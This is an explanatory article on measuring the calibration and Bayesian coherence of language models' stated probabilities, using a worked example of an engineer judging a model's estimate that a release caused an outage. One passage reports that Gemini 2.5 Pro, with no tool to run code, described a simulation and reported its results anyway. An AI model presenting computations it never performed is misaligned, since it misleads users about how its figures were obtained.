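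For the outages, the base rate is 50%, and the score is 0.014 − 0.0305 + 0.25 = 0.2335. The calibration term (0.014) is the penalty for writing 80% where 60% was right. The discrimination term (0.0305) is the credit for sorting outages into groups with different observed shares. The base-rate uncertainty (0.25) is the score someone would get if they knew only that releases cause half of all outages, and no forecaster can change it.

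Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If the engineer reads every 80% as 60%, and corrects the other rows in the same way, the calibration term disappears and the score becomes 0.2195. She can't repair discrimination this way, because relabelling the groups doesn't move any outages between them.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the score from the ranking test that Meyer and colleagues applied to trivia answers, with ties counted as half. The engineer's model scores just under 70%.

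### A perfectly calibrated answer with no use

A model that wrote 50% for all 200 outages would be calibrated without reading anything, like the model that wrote 80% whenever a log appeared. Its ECE would be zero because releases caused exactly half of the outages, but its figures would not help identify which releases were responsible. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about constant confidence equal to a model's overall accuracy in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

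This constant answer has a lower ECE than the engineer's model (9.5 points). The Brier score correctly ranks the model as better, with 0.2335 against 0.25 for the constant, because it also accounts for discrimination. This weakness of ECE is easy to overlook when a model is nearly always right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can then produce a deceptively low ECE.

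### How many cases are enough

If a model's answers at 80% confidence each have an 80% chance of being correct, the share correct in $n$ independent cases will fall within about $1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n}$ of 80% in 95 samples out of 100. For 100 cases, that margin is about 8 percentage points, so any share from 72% to 88% is compatible with perfect calibration. Narrowing the margin to 2.5 points takes about 1,000 cases. These counts cover only the 80% level, so testing a model that spreads its answers evenly over ten levels takes ten times as many cases in total.

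The engineer had 50 outages at 80%, so chance alone could shift the observed rate by about 11 points either way. Her 20-point gap is well outside that range, but the 10-point gaps at 60% and 90% could be chance, so she has established only that the model's 80% is too high. Near the top of the scale, even 100 cases are of little use, because a true 99% produces one failure on average and a true 97% produces three, and chance can easily account for that difference.

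Small samples also inflate ECE, because accidental gaps in either direction add to it. With the engineer's outage counts, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 5 points. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) therefore recommends reporting an interval and checking whether it includes zero. Intervals are usually calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the data at random with replacement and recalculates the error each time. The paper shows that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, especially for models that are close to calibrated.

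These checks assume that the cases are independent. Ten outages caused by the same faulty database are closer to one case than to ten, and asking the same question three times does not triple the evidence. *Blind Spots* (2026), which tests models on command-line tasks, accounts for repeated attempts by resampling whole tasks instead of individual attempts.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

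Most published tests ask how likely the model's own answer is to be right, whereas the engineer asks about a fixed claim.

With a yes-or-no question, she can convert a probability for the release into confidence in an answer, since 20% for the release is the same as 80% confidence in "no". After conversion, the 20% and 80% rows of her table become 90 answers at 80% confidence, of which 60, or 67%, were right. But the "no" answers were right 75% of the time and the "yes" answers only 60%, so the combined figure would lead her to trust "yes" too much and "no" too little. With several possible causes, she can't convert the figures at all, because she can't tell from 40% for "a failed disk" how much of the other 60% belongs to the release.

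A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on whose answer it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained for conversation were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A test of a model's confidence in its own answers could therefore show more overconfidence than the engineer would find by asking about a claim of her own.

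Researchers also ask a model to estimate its probability of success before it tries a task. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimizing models for self-consistency, describes how to score such a forecast against the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question. *Blind Spots* shows a model the task instruction, averages five estimates and compares the average with the model's actual success rate. Whether the model succeeds depends on the time and tools it gets, which don't affect whether a release caused an outage.

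### How current models do

Developers seldom publish calibration results, which show how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports and model cards they checked for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included calibration results and documented how training on human feedback affected calibration, but reports on later releases left such results out. The evidence therefore comes mostly from outside researchers.

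*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. It uses 200 multiple-choice questions, written for the test and kept private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a given day. Fifteen models answered each question three times, giving a whole-number probability that each answer was right. One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question did the same. The constant-answer column in the table was calculated for this report from each accuracy figure, and shows the score for always stating that accuracy as the confidence.

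| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant answer | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 8.6 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 34.4 |

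ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores are a weak basis for this, because the top two tie at 0.103 and Claude Opus 4.6 comes first only before rounding. A version of ECE that replaces bins with a smooth curve separates them better, at 5.9 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The constant answers point the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 improves on its constant by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by only 0.040, so much of Gemini's good score comes from being right more often.

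The researchers also count five models that did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. That benchmark suits a model with 25% accuracy, and none of the five had accuracy close to that. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than it would have by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, and its confidence would mislead a reader who took it at face value. On the supposedly unknowable questions, strong models stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, so they were underconfident.

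Difficulty explains much of the variation between tests. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study of 11 models, committing to their analysis before they collected the data. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting invented answers, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

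Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a set in which little besides difficulty changes. Each question gives a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the real probability for any guess, so each question tests calibration directly, without the noise of single outcomes. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the real probability was 92.0%.

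The models' confidence moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Studies of people have found the same pattern, which Michael and colleagues attribute to noise. Confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. Models that reason at length before answering did much better. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, against 0.48 for the other models, and their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.7 points, against 15.0. The life tables may have been in the models' training data, and all the models, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now more than a year old.

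The tests of newer models are smaller. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Of its 20 answers with a confidence between 80% and 89%, only 65% were right.

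Because the three answers to each question are not independent, the uncertainty on GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy over 41 questions could be as much as 11 or 12 points either way. The model's gap of more than 15 points is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Sánchez, who works for the company that built the test, also found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different date format or abbreviation. Across all six models, with irrelevant documents added to the folder, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more. A provisional regrading cut that share to about 50%.

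On very hard problems, a model's stated confidence can far exceed its success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Removing those that had already been solved or were badly stated left 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, and it resolved nine, or 10.3%.

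The Brier score was 0.351. Splitting it by the published confidence bands gives roughly 0.267 for calibration, 0.010 for discrimination and 0.093 for base-rate uncertainty, so nearly all the avoidable loss is miscalibration. A forecaster who wrote 10% for every problem would have scored 0.093. The forecasts still had some value for choosing which problems to work on, since the model resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

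That ranking is uncertain because it rests on only nine successes. The selection also exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks problems it rates above 50% will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated, even if its errors across all open problems average zero. Khaitan and colleagues add that the outcomes came from an exploratory campaign with no fixed budget.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has a similar bias. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a question could enter the set only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of 1 May 2026, with calibration errors of 38 points for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This measure squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root,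 so it gives large gaps extra weight. The errors are far bigger than in *Confidence Bench*, which tested the same version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model's measured overconfidence is 9 or 51 points, depending on the questions.

### Why calibration doesn't carry over

The same model can be calibrated on one set of questions and overconfident on another. Suppose it states 90% confidence on every question, and is right on 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. If four-fifths of the questions are easy, it is right 90% of the time and is perfectly calibrated on that set. If half are easy, it is right 82.5% of the time, and if all are hard, it is right 70% of the time.

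A model's confidence can fall too little when problems get harder. Wang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, already trained with a reward for calibration, on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

On some tasks, answers given with higher confidence are no more likely to be correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models judge which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure mainly indicated which model had produced it. By contrast, Meyer and colleagues found that written confidence ranked answers to trivia questions very well.

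A correction that improves confidence figures on one set of questions may not work on another. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested this with two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K and the harder GSMHard. Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, but those fitted on GSMHard generally made it worse on GSM8K. A likely reason is that the harder set needs a larger reduction in confidence, which is too large for easier questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted confidence from models' internal activity and found no stable improvement when it trained on one type of task (factual recall, logic or mathematics) and tested on another.

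*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), by contrast, fitted a correction on each of three datasets in turn and found improvements on all three every time. If a model is overconfident on every dataset, a correction that lowers its confidence will usually help, even when the amount is wrong. A model's errors may therefore be in the same direction across datasets even when they differ in size.

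For the engineer, a table built from 200 of her own company's past outages after releases is a better guide to the next such outage than any benchmark. It is much less useful for judging the same model's 80% confidence about whether a customer will cancel a contract, and it goes out of date if the company switches models or if releases start causing a different share of its outages.

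## Testing an update against the rules of probability

The engineer needs a couple of hundred past outages to learn whether this model's 80% tends to be too high, and even those reveal little about the update in front of her. She can check that update the same afternoon with the coherence test that Atwell and colleagues use.

### Auditing one update

The audit needs two more figures from the model. In fresh conversations that describe the outage but leave out the log, the engineer asks how likely the log would be to show database timeouts starting within five minutes of the release if the release caused the outage. In other conversations, she asks how likely the same log entries would be if something else caused it. She repeats each question and averages the answers, as she did for the prior. Suppose the averages are 60% and 40%.

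The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The prior of 60% also corresponds to odds of 1.5, so the posterior odds should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. The model wrote 80%. Its stated probability therefore rose by 4.3 decibans of weight of evidence after it saw the log, while the likelihood ratio from its other answers supports a rise of 1.8.

The engineer asks about a feature of the log because any exact log is very improbable whatever the cause. If she pasted in the whole file and asked for its probability, the model might write 2% and 1%. Because those figures are rounded, the ratio between them could be anywhere from 1 to 5. By contrast, even if the 60% and the 40% are each off by up to five points, the implied posterior stays between 65% and 74%.

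A description of one feature leaves out other details in the log. If the log also contains an error message that names a function from the new release, the 80% reflects that message but the two likelihoods don't. To test for this, she can ask for the posterior again with her one-line description in place of the log. If the model now writes 70%, the missing detail explains most of the gap, and she should add it to the description and repeat the audit.

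### What a mismatch proves

The prior, the two likelihoods and the posterior can't all belong to one consistent set of probabilities, so at least one of them is wrong. Bayes' rule doesn't identify which. The engineer could restore agreement by changing any of three figures:

| Figure to change, keeping the other three | Stated | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 80% | 69% |
| Prior | 60% | 73% |
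| Such a log if something else was the cause | 40% | 22.5% |
| Such a log if the release was the cause | 60% | 107% (impossible) |

The last row shows that, with the 40% figure unchanged, the posterior would reach only 79% even if a release at fault were certain to produce such a log.

The 69% is the corrected answer only if the likelihoods are sound, and Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that they are in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced updates close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the final task than an exact Bayesian calculation. They conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is faulty. If so, exact arithmetic carries the fault through to the posterior. The model's 80% might likewise be a better judgement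 of the whole case than anyone could put together from its answers about the parts.

In another study, the posterior seems to be the less reliable figure. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) reports that models' priors were often more accurate than their posteriors, even though the posteriors were based on more information. The two results are compatible, because the first compares the stated posterior with a calculated one and the second compares it with the prior. But an engineer can't assume that the same estimate is always at fault.

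A mismatch also doesn't show that the model is misreporting anything. People often hold beliefs that don't fit together, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can hold such beliefs sincerely.

### How the audit can disturb the answer

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports an audit of this kind on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, with 420 conversations each. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated how likely it was that the man was the doctor, then estimated this again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery.

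The stated posteriors were close to the calculated ones. However, in at least 99% of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. A likelihood of zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the calculated posterior 100%, whatever the prior. When Claude gave its posterior before the likelihoods, its median answer was 95%, which is five percentage points below the calculated figure but infinitely far below it in decibans. The engineer should treat a likelihood of 0% or 100% as out of range and ask again for an answer with decimals.

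The order of the questions mattered more than the small gap. When Claude gave the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 100%. It had just written that no nurse performs surgery, which it could use as the premise of a proof. Asking for the likelihoods and then the posterior in one conversation is therefore likely to produce better agreement than the model would show unprompted, so the engineer uses separate conversations.

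### Checks that need no likelihoods

Some rules apply to the figures at a single moment, without an update. A claim and its negation must sum to 100%, so if the release has 80%, "something other than the release" must have 20%. A broader claim can't be less probable than a narrower one it contains, so "the release caused the outage" must be at least as probable as "the release caused the outage by using up the database connections". Two wordings of the same claim must get the same figure.

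The traditional argument for these rules uses bets. It treats each probability as a fair price, so 80% means that a ticket worth $1 if the release caused the outage should sell for 80 cents. If the model gives the release 80% and "something else" 30%, a trader who accepts those prices would buy both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the trader loses 10 cents whatever caused the outage. If the two figures summed to 90%, the trader would lose 10 cents by selling both tickets. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

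Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for such bets in forecasts of real events. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that they would close below $140. A trader at those prices buys the $140 ticket for 90 cents and sells the $150 ticket for 80 cents, spending 10 cents overall. Any close below $140 is also below $150, so whenever the first ticket pays out, the trader owes the same amount on the second and cannot recover the 10 cents.

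If an update breaks Bayes' rule, a bettor can also guarantee a profit through bets at the model's stated probabilities, provided the bettor knows in advance that the model will write 80% on seeing such a log. The model's prior and likelihoods imply a 52% probability of the log appearing.

1. Before the log arrives, the bettor buys from the trader, for $69.23, a ticket worth $100 if the release was to blame. If no such log turns up, the trader refunds the price.
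2. The bettor also sells the trader, for $5.60, a ticket worth $10.77 if such a log does turn up.
3. If it turns up, the bettor sells the trader a $100 ticket on the release for the new price of $80.

If there is a log, the payouts on the two $100 tickets cancel. The $10.77 the trader lost on the tickets' prices is offset by the $10.77 collected from the bet on the log, so the trader is still down the $5.60. If there is no log, the trader refunds the $69.23 and is also down $5.60.

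The argument works even if nobody places these bets, because it shows that the prices can't all be fair and so the probabilities can't all be right. In practice, though, the size of the loss matters. Figures of 60% for a claim and 41% for its negation also allow a sure-loss bet, but a one-point error should hardly worry the engineer.

Filbry and colleagues count any discrepancy as a failure, because a bettor can exploit even a small one by raising the stakes. They gave three models ten scenarios for each of the three rules. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the failure rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. A model's answers vary between runs, so a model whose average answers were perfectly coherent would still fail some of these tests. A few of the paired questions also differ in meaning. For example, a court can block a government rule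 temporarily without striking it down. Neither problem explains a case like Gemini's, which gave 35% for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and 88% for no blockade, a total of 123%.

Within a single conversation, the failures fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but don't hold the same beliefs from one conversation to the next. A model that can see its earlier answer of 35% can pass the test by subtracting it from 100, so passing within one conversation is weak evidence of how the model arrived at 35%.

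### Which way the sums go wrong

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already tested four leading models of the time against such rules, using combinations of probabilities that must equal zero. For example, the probability of A plus that of B, minus that of "A and B", minus that of "A or B", is zero for any two events. The totals from the models' answers deviated systematically from zero, much as people's do. Repeated answers to the same question also varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near the ends. A reader repeating a question can therefore expect more noise around 60% than around 95%.

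Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, kept track of the direction of the error. They gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of the good outcome and of the bad one. Their score, which they call skew, is

$$\text{Skew} = s^{+} - (100 - s^{-})$$

where $s^{+}$ is the percentage for the good outcome and $s^{-}$ the percentage for the bad one. None of the 16 averaged zero. Fourteen had positive scores, from 4.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro through 10.0 for GPT-5.4 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

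Cho and Koshiyama's formula doesn't justify their calling positive scores optimism and negative ones pessimism. It simplifies to $s^{+} + s^{-} - 100$, which treats the two outcomes identically. A model that always overstated the probability of failure by 10 points and judged the probability of success correctly would score +10 and count as optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama notice part of the problem, since they describe GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both outcomes. The scores do show that most of these models assign too much probability to whichever outcome they are asked about.

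This matters for the outage, because the engineer's question names the release. If the model gives 80% for the release and 30% for something else, she can average the 80% with the 70% that the second answer implies to get 75%. If the sum was also ten points too high before the log, at 60% and 50%, the corrected prior is 55%. The update is still 20 points, but it is now 3.9 decibans instead of 4.3. An excess that stays the same before and after the log therefore distorts the probabilities themselves more than the change between them.

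*OptimismBench* also includes tests closer to updating. In one, the model judges a four-step series in which each step adds evidence in the same direction, so the probability should never reverse direction. Five models reversed direction on 27 to 47% of these items, but rated a combination of two events as more probable than one of the events alone on at most 10% of items. Part of this difference may be noise, because the right probabilities for neighbouring steps are often similar and a little scatter can put them in the wrong order. Even so, a model that rarely commits the conjunction fallacy can mishandle a sequence of evidence. The engineer can run this test with edited logs that show 10, 100 and 1,000 timeouts after the release.

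### Auditing many updates together

A single update can fail the audit by chance. The engineer could audit many updates and plot the stated change in log odds for each against the change implied by the model's likelihoods. If the model were coherent, every point would lie on the line y = x.

Imran and colleagues ran this test using token probabilities. In one of their ten categories, the text begins "My favourite author is", the rival endings include William Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and the evidence is a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers". For each pair of endings, they measured the odds before and after the evidence and, in a separate run, the probability of the evidence following each ending. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over 6,460 such cases, between the measured change in odds and the change implied by the probabilities of the evidence.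 It is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

The coefficient rose with size in nearly every comparison within a family of models. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). All the models were small and lacked the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the trend may not extend to the systems people consult. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same coefficient in games and found that updating got worse as the interaction went on. In early rounds, beliefs measured inside the model followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs the model wrote down.

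A correlation doesn't show whether a model's changes in confidence are the right size. A model that always moved 2.4 times as far as its likelihoods implied, as the 80% does, would have a perfect coefficient of 1, but the gradient would reveal the error. In the models that Imran and colleagues list in detail, the gradient ran from 0.30 to 0.48, so the stated changes were less than half the size of the implied ones. They don't know why, but they found that the shortfall was larger for more improbable evidence. Noise in the likelihoods would also flatten the line, so the models may underreact less than the gradient suggests.

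They had also tried averaging the squared difference between stated and implied changes, but they preferred the correlation because vague models get better scores on squared error. A model that spread its probability evenly over every possible next word would have stated and implied changes of zero, and therefore a perfect score of zero. Decisive models get worse scores. If one model's likelihoods imply a change of 2 decibans and it moves 1, and another's imply 10 and it moves 5, both move half as far as they should, but their squared errors are 1 and 25.

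The choice of measure can change the apparent effect of model size. Imran and colleagues cite work by Fluri and colleagues that found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suspect that the error-based measure used in that work hid an improvement. Anyone who reads that models are becoming more or less Bayesian should check which measure was used. Reporting both the correlation and the gradient is better than reporting either alone.

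### Comparison with exact posteriors

In the audits so far, the model supplied its own likelihoods. If a tester invents the problem instead, the tester sets the likelihoods, and Bayes' rule gives one right answer.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models by showing them the results of a biased coin, one flip at a time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). Eight heads in ten flips gives 9/12, or 75%. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but those of small models stayed too close to 50%, and those of larger models often moved too far towards 0% or 100% when the correct answer was still moderate.

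In a harder task, the models were given 50 film ratings from a user and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how much probability would have to shift to turn each model's distribution into the exact one. Llama with 70 billion parameters was closer than the 3-billion version on the user's type (45 points away, compared with 61) but further off on the rating (53 points, compared with 28). The exact calculation had an advantage over both models because it used full rating distributions, while they were given only averages.

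These results come from older models that answered without first reasoning at length. The confidence figures came from the token probabilities of the answer options. Kumaran and colleagues had to reduce such figures considerably to make them match accuracy, so some of the overshooting may come from how confidence was measured.

Filbry and colleagues tested how much reasoning helps. Their ProteinWorld puzzles describe invented proteins and give the exact distribution of each measurement for each protein. In one example, four proteins start out equally probable, and a single measurement makes one of them about 29 times as probable as the only plausible alternative. The exact posterior probabilities are 96.7% and 3.3%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B identified the most probable protein but gave 64.3% and 35.7%, a ratio of 1.8. With reasoning, it wrote out the formula, calculated each likelihood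 and got 96.7% and 3.3%.

The full test of these simpler puzzles had 40 runs of up to six experiments each, and the pattern was the same. Without reasoning, none of the five models updated accurately, and each ended up giving the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact reasoner that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers that ran out of space.

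In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, and a solver has to approximate it by simulating many random cases. Filbry and colleagues describe one such puzzle in detail, with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Protein | Exact posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
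| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

Using reasoning alone, the model correctly concluded that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it described the procedure and reported results anyway. When told not to simulate, it replaced whole distributions with their averages and gave 0% to two proteins whose correct combined probability was 42%. Given a tool for running code, it wrote a correct simulation and nearly matched the exact answer.

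Gemma didn't invent a simulation in the same situation, so not all models have this fault. If a model attributes its 80% to a calculation or a simulation, the engineer can easily guard against the fault by checking that the model had a tool for running one and that the tool's output contains the figure.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Each ProteinWorld prompt contained the prior and every distribution needed for the likelihoods, so these results don't show that a reasoning model with code can be trusted to update on the engineer's log. The model had to recognise the problem and do the mathematics, a skill many people lack. For an ordinary question like the engineer's, it also has to supply the likelihoods itself, because nobody can give it a table of how often faulty releases produce timeouts within five minutes. If those numbers are bad, the posterior will be bad too, even if the calculation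 is exact.

*OptimismBench* reports the same divide. When a scenario stated the rate, for example that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model repeated it and the skew was zero. The errors appeared only when the models had to estimate a probability themselves. Bayesian teaching, which trains models to imitate an exact reasoner, may improve how they combine probabilities without adding to their knowledge of databases.

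The other game in *From Prompts to Posteriors* is closer to an ordinary question. Models played Twenty Questions about animals, and Filbry and colleagues calculated the reference posterior from each model's own answers to questions such as whether a given animal swims. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with itself for up to ten questions. This is evidence only of consistency, because a model that wrongly thinks an animal can't swim will bring that error into both its stated probabilities and the reference posterior. The likelihoods were also easy, since most were close to 0 or 1.

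Likelihoods can also be systematically wrong. *BayesPath* (2026), which describes a system for reading pathology slides, adjusts for a model's tendency to favour certain answers whatever the input, for diagnoses it regularly confuses, and for overlapping observations that would otherwise be counted twice.

The engineer has a better source in her logs of 200 past outages, half of them caused by a release, because she can count the timeouts herself. Suppose they appear in 60 of the 100 logs from release outages and in 30 of the other 100. The ratio is 2, which raises the probability from 60% to 75%. With counts this small, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 2.8, so the posterior could be anywhere from 68% to 81%. That range includes both the 69% that the audit implied and the 80% that the model wrote. The audit proved that the model's figures conflict, but 200 outages are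 too few to determine which of them to change.

### Coherent figures can still be wrong

An update can pass this test, as it can any test of coherence, and still be unjustified or even go in the wrong direction. Suppose a model has come to believe that timeouts are a sign of a failed disk and seldom follow a bad release. It gives a log showing timeouts a probability of 20% if the release was to blame and 70% if it wasn't. It then lowers the probability that the release was to blame from 60% to 30%, exactly as Bayes' rule requires. If the engineer's counts are right, that probability should have risen to about 75%.

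The critic is right that passing these checks is poor evidence of accuracy, and adding more coherence checks won't change that. Failing them is more informative, because a contradiction means there is an error somewhere, and the engineer can find it before acting on the figure.

When the failure is simply that the probabilities don't add up to 100%, she can repair it in a way that is guaranteed to improve the score. Under the squared error from the Brier score, 80% for the release and 30% for something else give a total penalty of 0.13 if the release was to blame and 1.13 if it wasn't. Changing the figures to 75% and 25% lowers the penalty by 0.005 in either case, to 0.125 or 1.125. This improvement is tiny compared with the effect of being wrong about the release, which makes the penalty about nine times as large. Replacing the posterior of 80% with 69% and leaving the likelihoods alone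 has no such guarantee, because the likelihoods may be the figures that need to change.

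## Testing the size of updates against outcomes

The engineer's audit showed that the model's figures conflict, and her 200 incident reviews showed that its 80% estimates tend to be too high. She still doesn't know whether the model raised its confidence too much after reading the log. If 80% should have been 60%, the prior may already have been too high, or the model may have given the log too much weight. To tell these errors apart, she needs the model's figures from before and after it saw the evidence in many outages, and the true cause of each outage.

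If logs that raise the model's figure from 60% to 80% are worth 4.3 decibans, then among outages that start at a stated 60%, the odds of a faulty release should be 2.67 times as high when the log raised the figure to 80% as when it left the figure unchanged. The engineer can check this by counting how many outages in each group came from a faulty release.

### Fitting an update slope

Igoe and colleagues turned this comparison into a procedure for EDB-Bio, their biology benchmark. For outages, it works like this:

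1. Record the model's probability before and after each item of evidence, and the truth when it becomes known.
2. Convert each change to decibans, counting falls as negative.
3. Sort the updates into bands by starting probability, so that updates from about 60% stand beside other updates from about 60%.
4. Within each band, group the updates by size, from large falls to large rises. The group closest to zero is the baseline.
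5. Work out the odds of truth in each group, divide them by the baseline's odds and convert the ratio to decibans.
6. Plot the results against the stated updates and fit a straight line through the origin. Its gradient is the update slope.

These invented results are for 500 outages in one band, with starting figures of about 60%:

| Average stated update (decibans) | Release to blame | Something else | Odds of truth | Change from baseline (decibans) |
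|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 30 | 70 | 0.43 | −3.7 |
| −4 | 43 | 57 | 0.75 | −1.2 |
| 0 (baseline) | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| +4 | 60 | 40 | 1.50 | +1.8 |
| +10 | 72 | 28 | 2.57 | +4.1 |

Write $x_t$ for the average stated update in group $t$, measured from the baseline, and $\psi_t$ for the change in the odds of truth. The slope is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t x_t\,\psi_t}{\sum_t x_t^2}$$

which comes to 0.39 here. For each deciban that the model's figure moved, the odds of truth moved by 0.39 decibans. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size on average. A slope below 1 means overreaction, and a slope above 1 means underreaction.

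The model's starting figures in this example were also too high, since it stated 60% and the release was to blame in only half of the baseline outages. That error doesn't affect the slope, because every group in the band shares it. A slope mostly describes a model's largest updates, because the squares in the formula give each 10-deciban group about six times the influence of a 4-deciban group.

### What EDB-Bio found

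EDB-Bio has 96,000 hypotheses for training models. Each concerns how a drug changes a gene's activity in cancer cells, whether a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow, or whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait. The slopes come from 768 other hypotheses, each paired with 16 experimental results, for a total of 12,288 updates per model. Some results came from closely related experiments, and others were chosen to be irrelevant.

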